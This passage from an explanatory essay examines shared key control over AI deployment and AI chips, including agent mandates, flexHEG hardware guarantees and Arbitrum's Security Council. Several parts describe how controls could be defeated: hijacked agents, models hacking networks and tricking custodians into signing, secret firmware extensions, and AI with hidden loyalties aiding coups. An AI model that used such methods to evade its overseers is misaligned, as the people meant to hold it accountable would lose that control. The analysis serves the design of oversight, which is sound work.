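Dalugoda writes that companies' agents now routinely take thousands of consequential actions a day, including payments and changes to code. If the developer's agents take 3,000 such actions a day and each of the five custodians can properly review two requests, the custodians can complete ten reviews a day. At three reviews per decision, that is enough for three decisions, or one action in a thousand. Schrock therefore restricts EP-QUORUM to rare actions with serious consequences, and warns that adding approvers can make review worse if each feels less responsible.

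For the other 999 actions, the custodians can approve rules in advance. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a signed mandate that lists the tools an agent may use and the permitted values for each request, such as a maximum payment. The mandate also classifies each kind of action as automatic, subject to a person's confirmation, or forbidden. A program between the agent and its tools checks every request against the mandate, without using an AI model, and rejects anything the mandate does not cover. The tools accept connections only from this program, so the agent cannot bypass it. An agent can delegate its permissions to another agent but cannot widen them.

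Under such rules, a hijacked agent can do everything the mandate allows. If the mandate permits payments of up to $10,000, the agent can make a thousand payments totaling $10 million. A total limit of $50,000 a day would cap each day's loss even if nobody noticed the attack. Limits are harder to set for actions that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination, such as small training jobs that add up to a large one. Racioppi acknowledges that the rules restrict an agent's authority but cannot supply judgment.

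Racioppi is still building the system and has not reported any test results. The design also does not yet suit the five custodians, because it leaves open how to combine mandates from different organisations. Whoever operates the checking program could tamper with it, and outside timestamps on its log would help to reveal tampering but not prevent it. The program therefore fails the test if one custodian runs it alone. The custodians could require a 3-of-5 signature on each mandate, but changing a mandate may affect thousands of later actions, so it deserves at least as high a threshold as releasing a model.

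### When a model attacks the custodians

Every 3-of-5 rule assumes that an attacker would find it hard to take over three custodians, and that assumption has become less safe. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had given the network stronger defences than an earlier one and had not deliberately planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’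 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

If capable models raised each custodian's risk of compromise from 5% to 30%, again as an illustration, the chance of a hostile quorum under the 3-of-5 rule would rise from 0.12% to 16%, even if the custodians still failed independently. They may not fail independently, because attacking all five at once would take little more effort than attacking one. Buying from different vendors also helps less against an attacker who can quickly find a different flaw in each network.

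The custodians can keep their signing keys on devices that never connect to a network, as IANA does with the root key. A model that controls a custodian's network then cannot sign anything itself and has to deceive the custodian into signing. Telephoning the evaluator to confirm the model's digest may protect against that deception better than requiring a fourth signature, provided the model does not also control the telephone system.

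## Could states and institutions jointly hold the keys to AI hardware?

Servers that reject unsigned models cannot stop someone from running a model on other servers. Several proposals would therefore build enforcement into the AI chips and give the signing keys to states or international bodies. Without enough signatures, the chips would stop working or be unable to run certain kinds of work.

### One weekly signature for every chip

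Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described the simplest version in *d/acc* (2025). Every industrial AI chip would come with a small trusted chip that needs fresh signatures each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power, or compute, by 90–99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare for dangerously capable systems. Buterin would rely first on legal liability for harm caused by AI, and would add this control only if something stronger seemed necessary.

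The same three signatures would work on every device, so the signers could not stop one company's chips while exempting an army's. Chips could also require proof that the signatures are on a public blockchain. Buterin expects the scheme to burden developers little until a crisis. He thinks governments would be discouraged from extending it to home computers because going online every week would be a nuisance.

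A 3-of-3 rule for running chips is a 1-of-3 rule for stopping them. That makes a pause easy to start deliberately, but also easy to start by accident. If each body has a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing any given week, the chance of at least one unplanned worldwide stoppage in a year is

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 0.14,

or 14%. The bodies could release signatures several weeks ahead, much as IANA did during the pandemic, but each extra week would delay a real pause by a week.

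Because the scheme treats every chip alike, a smuggled chip in a secret data centre can use the same signatures as everyone else's. The bodies therefore could not stop one violator without stopping the whole industry. Buterin acknowledges that the scheme has flaws and is only a stopgap, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

### A chip whose rules a quorum can change

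"Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, would let the signers decide what chips may do, not only whether they run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two main parts. A guarantee processor can inspect and block data passing between the AI chip and the outside world. A secure enclosure around both chips reveals tampering or, in stronger versions, permanently disables the AI chip when someone tries to break in.

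David Dalrymple, who helped develop the idea at ARIA, a British government research agency, set out its requirements in a talk, *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025). He said that owners must be able to trust that the processor will never secretly spy on them, whatever updates it receives, and that the governing body must be able to block some computations, but only under policies it has disclosed.

One possible rule would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Counting them across thousands of chips is hard because the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B's would be 3,000, including A's 2,000. A would then add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the true total is 3,000. In Petrie and Aarne's design,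 each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed, attaches the list to all outgoing data, and keeps the highest count it has received for each chip.

A developer could evade the limit by bringing the results of one run into the next as "outside data". To prevent this, the processor could refuse large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had inspected the data or had seen its hash months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, a run of 10²⁷ operations would need ten stages and nine waits, or at least 27 months.

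Many other rules would be hard to write as a program. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that whether a computation is malicious often depends on how someone uses the result. They therefore also consider agreements in which flexHEGs only verify what each state's chips have done, and other governments decide how to respond to a violation.

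### The update check, line by line

If the chips do enforce rules, whoever can update the guarantee processor's firmware controls them. Petrie and Aarne publish pseudocode for an m-of-n check on firmware updates. Its inputs are the new firmware, a list of names with signatures, a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and the threshold m, which is the number of valid signatures required.

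1. Compute the SHA-256 digest of the new firmware.
2. Create an empty set of valid signers.
3. Take the next name and signature. If the name is not on the authorised list, skip it.
4. If the name is already in the set, skip it.
5. Otherwise, look up the signer's public key and check the signature against the digest. If it is valid, add the name to the set.
6. If the set now has m names, accept the update.
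7. If no signatures remain and the set has fewer than m names, reject the update.

Suppose the five custodians use this check with their 3-of-5 rule, and someone submits six signatures. The first, from the developer, is valid. The second is a duplicate from the developer, the third comes from a retired official who is not on the list, and the fourth is the regulator's signature on last month's firmware, which does not match the new digest, so none of these three count. The fifth and sixth, from the evaluator and the cloud operator, are valid. They bring the count to three, and the processor accepts the update.

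These are ordinary separate signatures, so the design does not have to wait for post-quantum threshold signatures. However, the check compares names rather than keys, so one key listed under two names would count twice. It would also accept firmware from two years ago, because the old signatures are still valid. To prevent this, the chip needs rollback protection, typically a stored version number that can only go up. Petrie and Aarne also suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority for new firmware and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a fixed range.

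An operator who dislikes a new rule could choose not to install the update. To prevent this, the processor could require a periodic licence that states the oldest firmware version it may run. With three-month licences, an operator could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Dalrymple wants chips to receive authenticated rules perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an emergency. He suggests a one-way link that lets rules in but no data out. People could not review all 52,560 messages a year that a ten-minute cycle would produce, so software would have to sign the routine ones, and a human quorum could at most approve changes to the rules.

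### Unanimity or a supermajority?

Aarne and Petrie's basic plan gives keys to a small group of major states or blocs and requires all of them to sign each change. Unanimity protects every member from rules that the others might use against it. It also means that a new restriction takes effect only if the member least worried about AI accepts it. Adding members makes agreement less likely. If each member has an independent 80% chance of accepting a proposed rule, a group of three will approve it 51% of the time, but a group of ten only 11%. If the chips start with strict rules, however, the most cautious member can block every relaxation.

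With a supermajority, one reluctant state could not block a necessary rule, but the others could combine against it. They might slow down a type of chip that it mainly uses, or threaten to do so until it shared its technology. Under an m-of-n rule, a state can block changes alone only if it has at least n−m+1 votes. Aarne and Petrie give n−m, which is one too few. Under a 7-of-10 rule, a state needs four votes to block a change, because if it had only three, the other seven would be enough to pass it.

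Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes for a veto. One reason they see for a state to accept fewer is that a supermajority can restrain any country that becomes too powerful, and a state may not know whether it will be that country or one threatened by it. This seems less persuasive for the current leaders in AI, who have a good idea which they would be. Smaller states could share one key as a bloc, which would give them some influence without adding many vetoes.

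### Expiry dates, hostages and secret extensions

In the basic plan, firmware expires after, say, three months, and a chip without an update locks down. Expiry keeps everyone on the current rules, but if every member must sign each update, any one of them can shut down the world's chips by refusing. A state that had secretly found a way around the mechanism would gain the most from refusing, since its own chips would keep working.

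Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of members extend the existing firmware when the whole group cannot agree on a replacement. But if extensions are too easy to obtain, a state could sign a stricter rule in public and an extension of the old one in secret. It could then run the old firmware in some of its data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer version existed. For three blocs, the options are as follows:

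| Signatures needed for an extension | Blocs needed to extend old rules secretly | Blocs needed to block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Raising the number of required signatures makes it harder for a few signers to misuse the keys but easier for a few to block their use. Requiring two of the three blocs to sign seems the best compromise, although any two could still put pressure on the third.

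Technical measures could make secret extensions harder. Chips could prove to inspectors which firmware they are running, but a state could claim that the chips on the old version had gone missing. Alternatively, each member could keep its signing key in a guarantee processor that refuses to sign two conflicting versions, though Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. Buterin's requirement of publication on a blockchain might also help, because the other members would see any extension that worked, if the chips could reliably check for publication.

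One could also see the veto as an advantage. Aarne and Petrie note that it would allow AI development to continue only if all major parties consent, which is close to what Buterin wants. They think this is more feasible if the veto covers only chips used for research and development, while chips that run existing models can fall back on permanent rules.

### Rights that no quorum can revoke

A fallback, or baseline, ruleset is the set of restrictions a chip can always return to when its current rules expire. It might allow any computation on a small enough group of chips, and the use of models the authorities have already approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. A fallback would make refusing to sign a much weaker threat, because hospitals and businesses could keep using approved models. It might also make a supermajority more acceptable to states without a veto,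 though major powers would probably still object to losing the ability to train advanced models.

A fallback's permanence is reassuring but also dangerous. If someone finds a security flaw in the fallback, the quorum cannot force users to install a fix. The designers must also guess how much computing will remain safe, while better algorithms steadily increase what a small group of chips can do.

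The signers might also want to bind their successors. Dalrymple wants updates to be able to permanently rule out certain future policies, but nobody knows how to express a promise such as "no future rule may disadvantage a particular state" in a form a chip can check. A ratchet, which allows rules only to become looser, is more practical. Chip makers could implement it by making updates voluntary, since users would install only those that gave them more freedom. A ratchet would suit chips that start with very strict rules after a serious accident, but it would prevent the signers from tightening the rules in response to a newly discovered danger.

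### Chips outside the system

These rules affect only chips with a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEGs would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If one started in December 2026, this would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034.

The older chips would remain at that point. If total compute doubled every year and every new chip complied, non-compliant chips would make up 10% of the total after 3.3 years and 1% after 6.6 years. Buterin's pause could not cut compute by 90% before the first of those dates, or by 99% before the second.

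Petrie and Aarne reply that outside companies could add guarantee processors to existing chips, for example by replacing their network cards. States would also have to register older chips and let inspectors look for undeclared data centres. They accept that some people would evade the system with small numbers of chips, but argue that it could still govern the most powerful models.

If each chip needed its own licence, a government could refuse to renew the licences of chips that go missing. This would also give that government power over particular users and remove the equal treatment that Buterin values. To limit abuse, a chip could accept a licence from any one of several major states, so it would stop only if all of them refused.

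### When one state breaks the mechanism

A software flaw could let one state unlock thousands of its chips at once. If changes required unanimous approval, that state could then veto both a repair and any loosening of the rules for everyone else, making it the only state free to train whatever it liked. Aarne and Petrie say that even the possibility of this might make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states.

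A lower threshold for repairs would not solve this cleanly, because the chip receives only new firmware and cannot distinguish a genuine repair from a hostile rule labeled as one. If all but one of the members could approve a repair, they could also install a hostile rule against the remaining one.

Aarne and Petrie's main reply is that agreements based only on verification would probably be more stable, because the other states could start using their chips freely as soon as they detected cheating. They support this with a simple model of two rival powers. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning an AI race is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first to cheat wins when it does not, cheating does not pay as long as

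W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if p is above 74%. Fast detection keeps p closer to 50%, while a secret way around enforced rules could raise it considerably.

The conclusion depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, cheating becomes the better choice once p exceeds 56%. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the original threshold falls from 74% to 68%. Verification is also dangerous, because a broken agreement would leave both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips and a strong reason to hurry.

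### Can an enclosure keep a state out?

A chip's owner can attack it in private for years, and a state can use its best laboratories to do so. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that it is "currently unclear" how hard it would be for nation-states to defeat such enclosures. Dalrymple cites a project by DARPA, the American defence research agency, and is confident that mathematical proofs can rid software of exploitable bugs, but is less certain about protection against physical attacks. Researchers have found flaws in certified HSMs, which is a reason for caution about both software and physical protections.

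The designers do not need every enclosure to be unbreakable. Training a frontier model takes very many chips, so an attack that requires weeks of skilled work on each one would be of little use, and inspectors might notice the damage. A break matters far more if it reveals a secret or flaw that unlocks every chip of the same type.

States may also suspect whoever designed the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, with the chip locking down if the processors' outputs differ. They also suggest that each bloc could build one of two nested enclosures. They give an increase in overhead from 5% to 10% as an example of what would be tolerable. The two processors would in effect impose a 2-of-2 rule inside every chip, so either bloc's processor could stop the chip from working. Petrie and colleagues had earlier proposed three processors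 that decide by a two-thirds vote, which would tolerate one faulty or hostile processor.

### Where the hardware and the law stand

A chip with all these features remains a research project. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) set a target of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and colleagues described work on a proof of concept for under $5,000 a unit that was not meant to be fully secure. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, but the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still lists flexHEG-based verification, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences as needing research and development.

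The lack of a finished design probably reflects low demand more than high cost, since the estimated sums are small for governments and AI companies. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. IFP, an American think tank, proposes spending about $30 million over three years to reach a mature prototype, and doubts that industry would build one alone.

Location tracking is much further along. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that a method for inferring a chip's location from signal delays has been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips. The proposed US Chip Security Act would require exporters to have a way to detect whether advanced chips have been diverted to forbidden destinations. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) says that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the government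 a year to impose this requirement and a choice of methods, including location signals and periodic inspections. Rehman objects that owners could move incriminating chips before an inspection they knew was coming. In mid-November Congress was still negotiating whether to include the act in its annual defence bill, and a final text was expected in December.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, says the company's representatives privately told him it could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Foster's account from MIT Technology Review.

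The act would not create a quorum or a pause button. According to Reuters, Foster's original plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a later draft that avoids mandatory kill switches, excludes consumer hardware and postpones more invasive controls until after a feasibility study.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers, would go much further by letting an Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify that their owners were complying. Governments show little sign of accepting such a power. Aarne and Petrie think even their own proposal, or anything like it, is unlikely to be adopted until major governments believe that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. They add that governments that believed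 this would impose controls anyway, and that flexHEGs could make those controls more open and more widely shared.

For now, American legislators are considering controls that one country would run. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an objection that foreign governments may avoid American chips if they distrust the tracking. Joint control of the keys could answer that objection. Dalrymple suggests that a system could begin under one state and admit others later. The chips would then need to accept new signers, and the first state would have to agree to add them.

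## Who controls the quorum itself?

A state that starts alone and decides who else may join keeps control of the quorum for as long as it likes. So does anyone who can choose the key holders, change how many there are or how many must sign, replace the program that checks signatures, or use an emergency key that bypasses the quorum.

The effective threshold for an action is the lowest threshold among all the ways to carry it out. Suppose releasing a model takes four of the five custodians, but any two can approve a software update for the servers. Those two can install a program that asks for no signatures, so the effective rule for releases is 2-of-5. With the earlier 5% figure, the chance of a hostile quorum is 2.3% instead of 0.003%. If the cloud operator also holds an emergency key that can replace the program, the chance is at least 5%.

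### Handing over the keys

With separate signatures, changing the members means editing a list of keys. Once an enforcement point has removed a key from its list, that key is useless there, even if someone still has a copy. But every enforcement point's list has to be updated. Arbitrum's *Security Council Election and Membership Management* explains that a change to the council that protects the Arbitrum blockchain network has to be made in four separate Safe wallets. A member removed from only three could still sign in the fourth.

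A threshold key is harder to hand over. The old holders can reshare it to a new group, which may have a different size and threshold, without changing the public key. Each member of an old quorum multiplies their share by their interpolation coefficient, which gives one part of the sum that would recover the secret. The member then splits that part into shares for the new group, as a dealer would, without revealing it. Each new member adds up the shares they receive to get their share of the key.

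In the running example, the parts of holders 1, 3 and 5 are 9, 13 and 2 modulo 17, which add up to the secret, 7. Suppose they hand over to three successors under a 2-of-3 rule, using the lines 9 + 2x, 13 + 5x and 2 + 4x. The successors' totals at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 12 and 6. Successors 1 and 2 have the coefficients 2 and −1, so they would compute

2 × 1 − 12 = −10,

which is 7 modulo 17.

The old shares still work, however, because they lie on the old curve, whose value at zero is also 7. Any three predecessors who kept their shares can still sign. Refreshing shares after a departure carries the same risk, but after a complete handover everyone in the former group is an outsider. The successors can remove the danger only by creating a new key and persuading every verifier to accept it.

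Resharing also lets the current holders choose their successors. Because it requires a quorum of old shares, nobody else can replace a group that refuses to leave unless the verifiers switch to a new public key. If members hold separate keys instead, someone outside the group can control the list of keys, as at Arbitrum.

### Arbitrum's twelve key holders

Arbitrum's highest authority is meant to be the ArbitrumDAO, in which holders of the ARB token vote. The DAO shares control of the network's software with a twelve-member Security Council. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* sets out the powers of each.

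| Action | Council | Token holders |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency upgrade | 9-of-12, with no delay | No route fast enough |
| Ordinary upgrade | 9-of-12, then about 18 days | Majority vote, typically at least 42 days in all |
| Removing a member early | Nine votes | Five-sixths majority, with a turnout of 10% of votable tokens |
| Choosing members | Nine votes, only to fill a removed member's seat until its next election | Yearly election of six |
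| Limiting or abolishing the council's powers | No formal power | Majority vote, typically at least 42 days in all |

The 18 days consist of an eight-day wait, about a week in which anyone can challenge the network's messages to Ethereum, and three more days. The delay gives users who object to a change time to withdraw their money.

Ordinary upgrades once needed seven signatures and a 13-day delay, according to Goverland. The DAO raised the threshold to nine after considering alternatives, including abolishing the lower-threshold wallet, according to a proposal on Tally. Using the 5% figures, the change cut the chance of a hostile quorum from one in two million to one in 2.7 billion, but raised the chance of a lockout from 0.001% to 0.22%. Four members can now block an upgrade, so the constitution recommends that no more than three be associated with any single entity.

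Nine members who agree face few formal limits. They can remove the other three, appoint replacements, and install any software without delay, presumably including a new version of the election program. The constitution allows emergency actions only in a true security emergency, but the wallet only checks the number of signatures.

The token holders may be unable to remove a member in practice. In a constitutional vote, votes in favour and abstentions must together equal at least half of the tokens delegated for voting, with a minimum of 150 million. That minimum applied to a vote in December 2026, so at most 300 million tokens were delegated. About 10 billion ARB exist, and unless more than two thirds of them are excluded from the count, the 10% turnout needed to remove a member would take more tokens than had been delegated. In that case, voters could more easily abolish the whole council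 through a constitutional vote than dismiss one member.

### Elections

Each election replaces half of the council. The DAO's own programs add the new members' keys to the wallets, so the outgoing members do not have to sign. Votes cast in the first week of the final round count in full. The weight of later votes falls steadily to zero over the next two weeks, which discourages large holders from waiting until the last moment to decide the result. BeInCrypto's *ArbitrumDAO Sends ARB Price Soaring With New Security Council Election* (2026) reports that the 2026 final round ran from 12 April to 3 May and that the six winners were due to take office after 21 May.

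Before the final round, the Arbitrum Foundation, a Cayman Islands organisation that supports the network, removes candidates who fail its compliance check. It may change its policy for every election. The check may be legally necessary, but it lets one organisation narrow the voters' choice.

Council terms used to last one year. A *[Constitutional] AIP* on council elections proposed doubling them and letting sitting members skip the nomination round. (An AIP is an Arbitrum Improvement Proposal.) A sitting member supported the longer terms in the discussion of an earlier version of that *[Constitutional] AIP*, arguing that frequent elections were exhausting and that councils work better when members serve longer. The constitution now sets two-year terms but does not mention skipping the nomination round.

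Members can also replace their own keys, but each replacement has to wait the full 18 days. According to an audit published by Arbitrum (2025), if a thief stole a newly elected member's key, the key-replacement feature could interfere with the council's attempt to remove that member.

### From repairing software to seizing money

The council has used its emergency power at least five times since September 2024. It first used it to fix flaws that could have stopped ordinary users from making transactions, according to the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024). In October 2025 it fixed another flaw about two hours after the Foundation alerted it, according to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025).

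In April 2026 the council used its power differently, to move stolen funds. Thieves had taken about $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service, and held 30,766 ether of it, worth about $71 million, on Arbitrum. The council temporarily changed the program that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum so that the council could send a transaction as if the thieves had sent it. It moved the ether to an address from which only the DAO could release it, then restored the original program. The council's account, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), dates this to 11:26 p.m. on 21 April, New York time. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared 23 hours before that, so the council's date must be a day late.

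Bitcoinist reports that Griff Green, a council member, described countless hours of debate beforehand, and that Arbitrum confirmed law enforcement had been involved. Most replies on Arbitrum's forum welcomed the result, but several asked when the council could do this again, since the same method would work against any user. The constitution gives a critical vulnerability in the network as an example of an emergency, but the network had no such flaw in this case. The thieves had robbed another service and kept some of the money on Arbitrum.

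The council's next action protected the DAO's authority. A flaw would have let anyone cut off the route by which the DAO's votes change software on Ethereum, leaving only the council able to make such changes. A council that wanted that power for itself could have left the flaw in place. The council fixed it on 24 May, 66 hours after learning of it, according to its second report of the year, also titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026).

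After the Binance theft in October, the council used the April method again to freeze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB. *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) reports that nine of the twelve members approved the freeze. Binance has asked the DAO to return the money. *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (CoinLab, 2026) reports that the vote had enough support to pass by 2 December and was due to close two days later, with at least 18 more days before any transfer. Returning the money therefore takes the voters about seven weeks, although nine council members can seize it immediately.

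### When a court gives the order

Key holders who judge independently can still be subject to the same court. A court would need power over nine members of Arbitrum's council to force an approval, and over four to prevent one. Under the custodians' 3-of-5 rule, it would need power over three to do either. If the developer, the cloud operator, the evaluator and the regulator were all in one country, its government could order or forbid a release, and the foreign counterpart could not override it. Requiring the counterpart's signature would prevent a forced release, but would also give a foreign state a veto.

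The KelpDAO case shows how quickly such orders can arrive. Families with American court judgments against North Korea claimed the frozen ether, arguing that North Korea had an interest in it. On 1 May 2026 their lawyers served a notice forbidding the DAO to move it. Gerstein, replying to a *[Constitutional] AIP* about the ether, posted the text on Arbitrum's forum, including a warning that disobedience was punishable as contempt of court. According to ForkLog, the case treated the DAO as a general partnership, whose members can be personally liable for its debts. One voter in the preliminary poll on the *[Constitutional] AIP* abstained because of the legal risk.

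yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* reports that a week later a federal judge in Manhattan let the DAO vote on sending the ether to a company, Aave LLC, but the restriction would still apply to the money after the transfer. The original plan had been to send it to a wallet under a 3-of-4 rule, with signers from four organisations. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) replaced this planned quorum with a single key holder, Aave LLC, partly to comply with the order. The order did not decide who should finally get the money.

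The Binance proposal tries to deal with such risks in advance. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that three Binance companies would cover, without limit, the legal costs of the Foundation, the council's members and Offchain Labs, Arbitrum's developer, and that the transfer would stop if a court forbade it. Key holders need such protection, but here the company that wants the money provides it. The five custodians should get their protection from someone with no stake in the release. Courts elsewhere may also intervene. DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* describes an order from Abu Dhabi that applies worldwide.

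Nobody can make key holders do something their keys cannot do. Arbitrum's council showed that it could move any user's coins, which gave future claimants a reason to ask courts to order it to do so. The council of ENS, a naming service on Ethereum, is a less useful target because its mandate is only to cancel malicious proposals, which requires four of its eight members to agree (ENS). Even that power could help members keep their seats if it let them cancel a proposal to replace them.

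### Does a quorum spread power or concentrate it?

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives a reason to want more key holders. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. AI systems that outperform the best human experts could replace them and be loyal to one leader, or secretly loyal to someone else. A few people could also keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies are most likely to stage such a coup. Their remedies include auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and sharing access to the most advanced systems among several parties.

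A quorum could partly restore leaders' dependence on other people, because a company's chief executive would need two outside custodians to deploy a model. Arbitrum modestly supports this, since no single member could have seized the ether and the members argued at length before acting. But a head of state might use the law to control three custodians, and requiring more signatures would not reveal a secret loyalty that the evaluator's audit had missed.

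Critics of Arbitrum's council worry about the opposite danger, that the quorum becomes the small group with too much power. They have some evidence. In two years the council went from repairing software to taking money from thieves, without a published rule for when it may do so, and its members now serve twice as long. But elections have continued, the council has left the release of the money it froze to the voters, and it fixed the flaw that threatened the voters' authority. Nine members could entrench themselves, but so far there is little sign that they have.

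Arbitrum's restraint may not carry over to AI. Its users can withdraw their money during the 18 days if they dislike a change, but people affected by a powerful model cannot escape its effects. Arbitrum's Security Council members also receive $5,000 worth of ARB a month, according to *Security Council Members*, so any who keep their tokens lose money if the price falls.

Dividing authority among custodians seems worth the risk that they will entrench themselves if they cannot choose their own successors or rewrite their own powers. Software can enforce part of these limits.

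| Safeguard | What software can enforce | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Delay on new members | A new key does not count until the delay ends | Watching for bad changes and cancelling them |
| Public log | Servers reject changes missing from the log | Reading the log and objecting |
| Higher threshold for amendments | Four signatures to change the list, the threshold or the program | Finding every other route to the same change |
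| Fixed terms | Keys stop working on a set date | Fair appointments, made in time |
| Limited emergency key | The key can pause a model but not replace software | Deciding what counts as an emergency |
| Independence | Two seats cannot use the same key | Separate employers, funders and jurisdictions |
| Removal of former members | Servers reject their old separate keys | Destroying old shares of a threshold key that is still in use |

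Expiring keys would force the custodians to renew their membership, but a late appointment could leave too few of them to act. Arbitrum avoids this by keeping members until their successors take office, which gives incumbents a reason to delay an election. The custodians could instead let expired members order a pause but not approve a release. Incumbents would then gain little by obstructing their replacements, and someone could still stop a harmful model.
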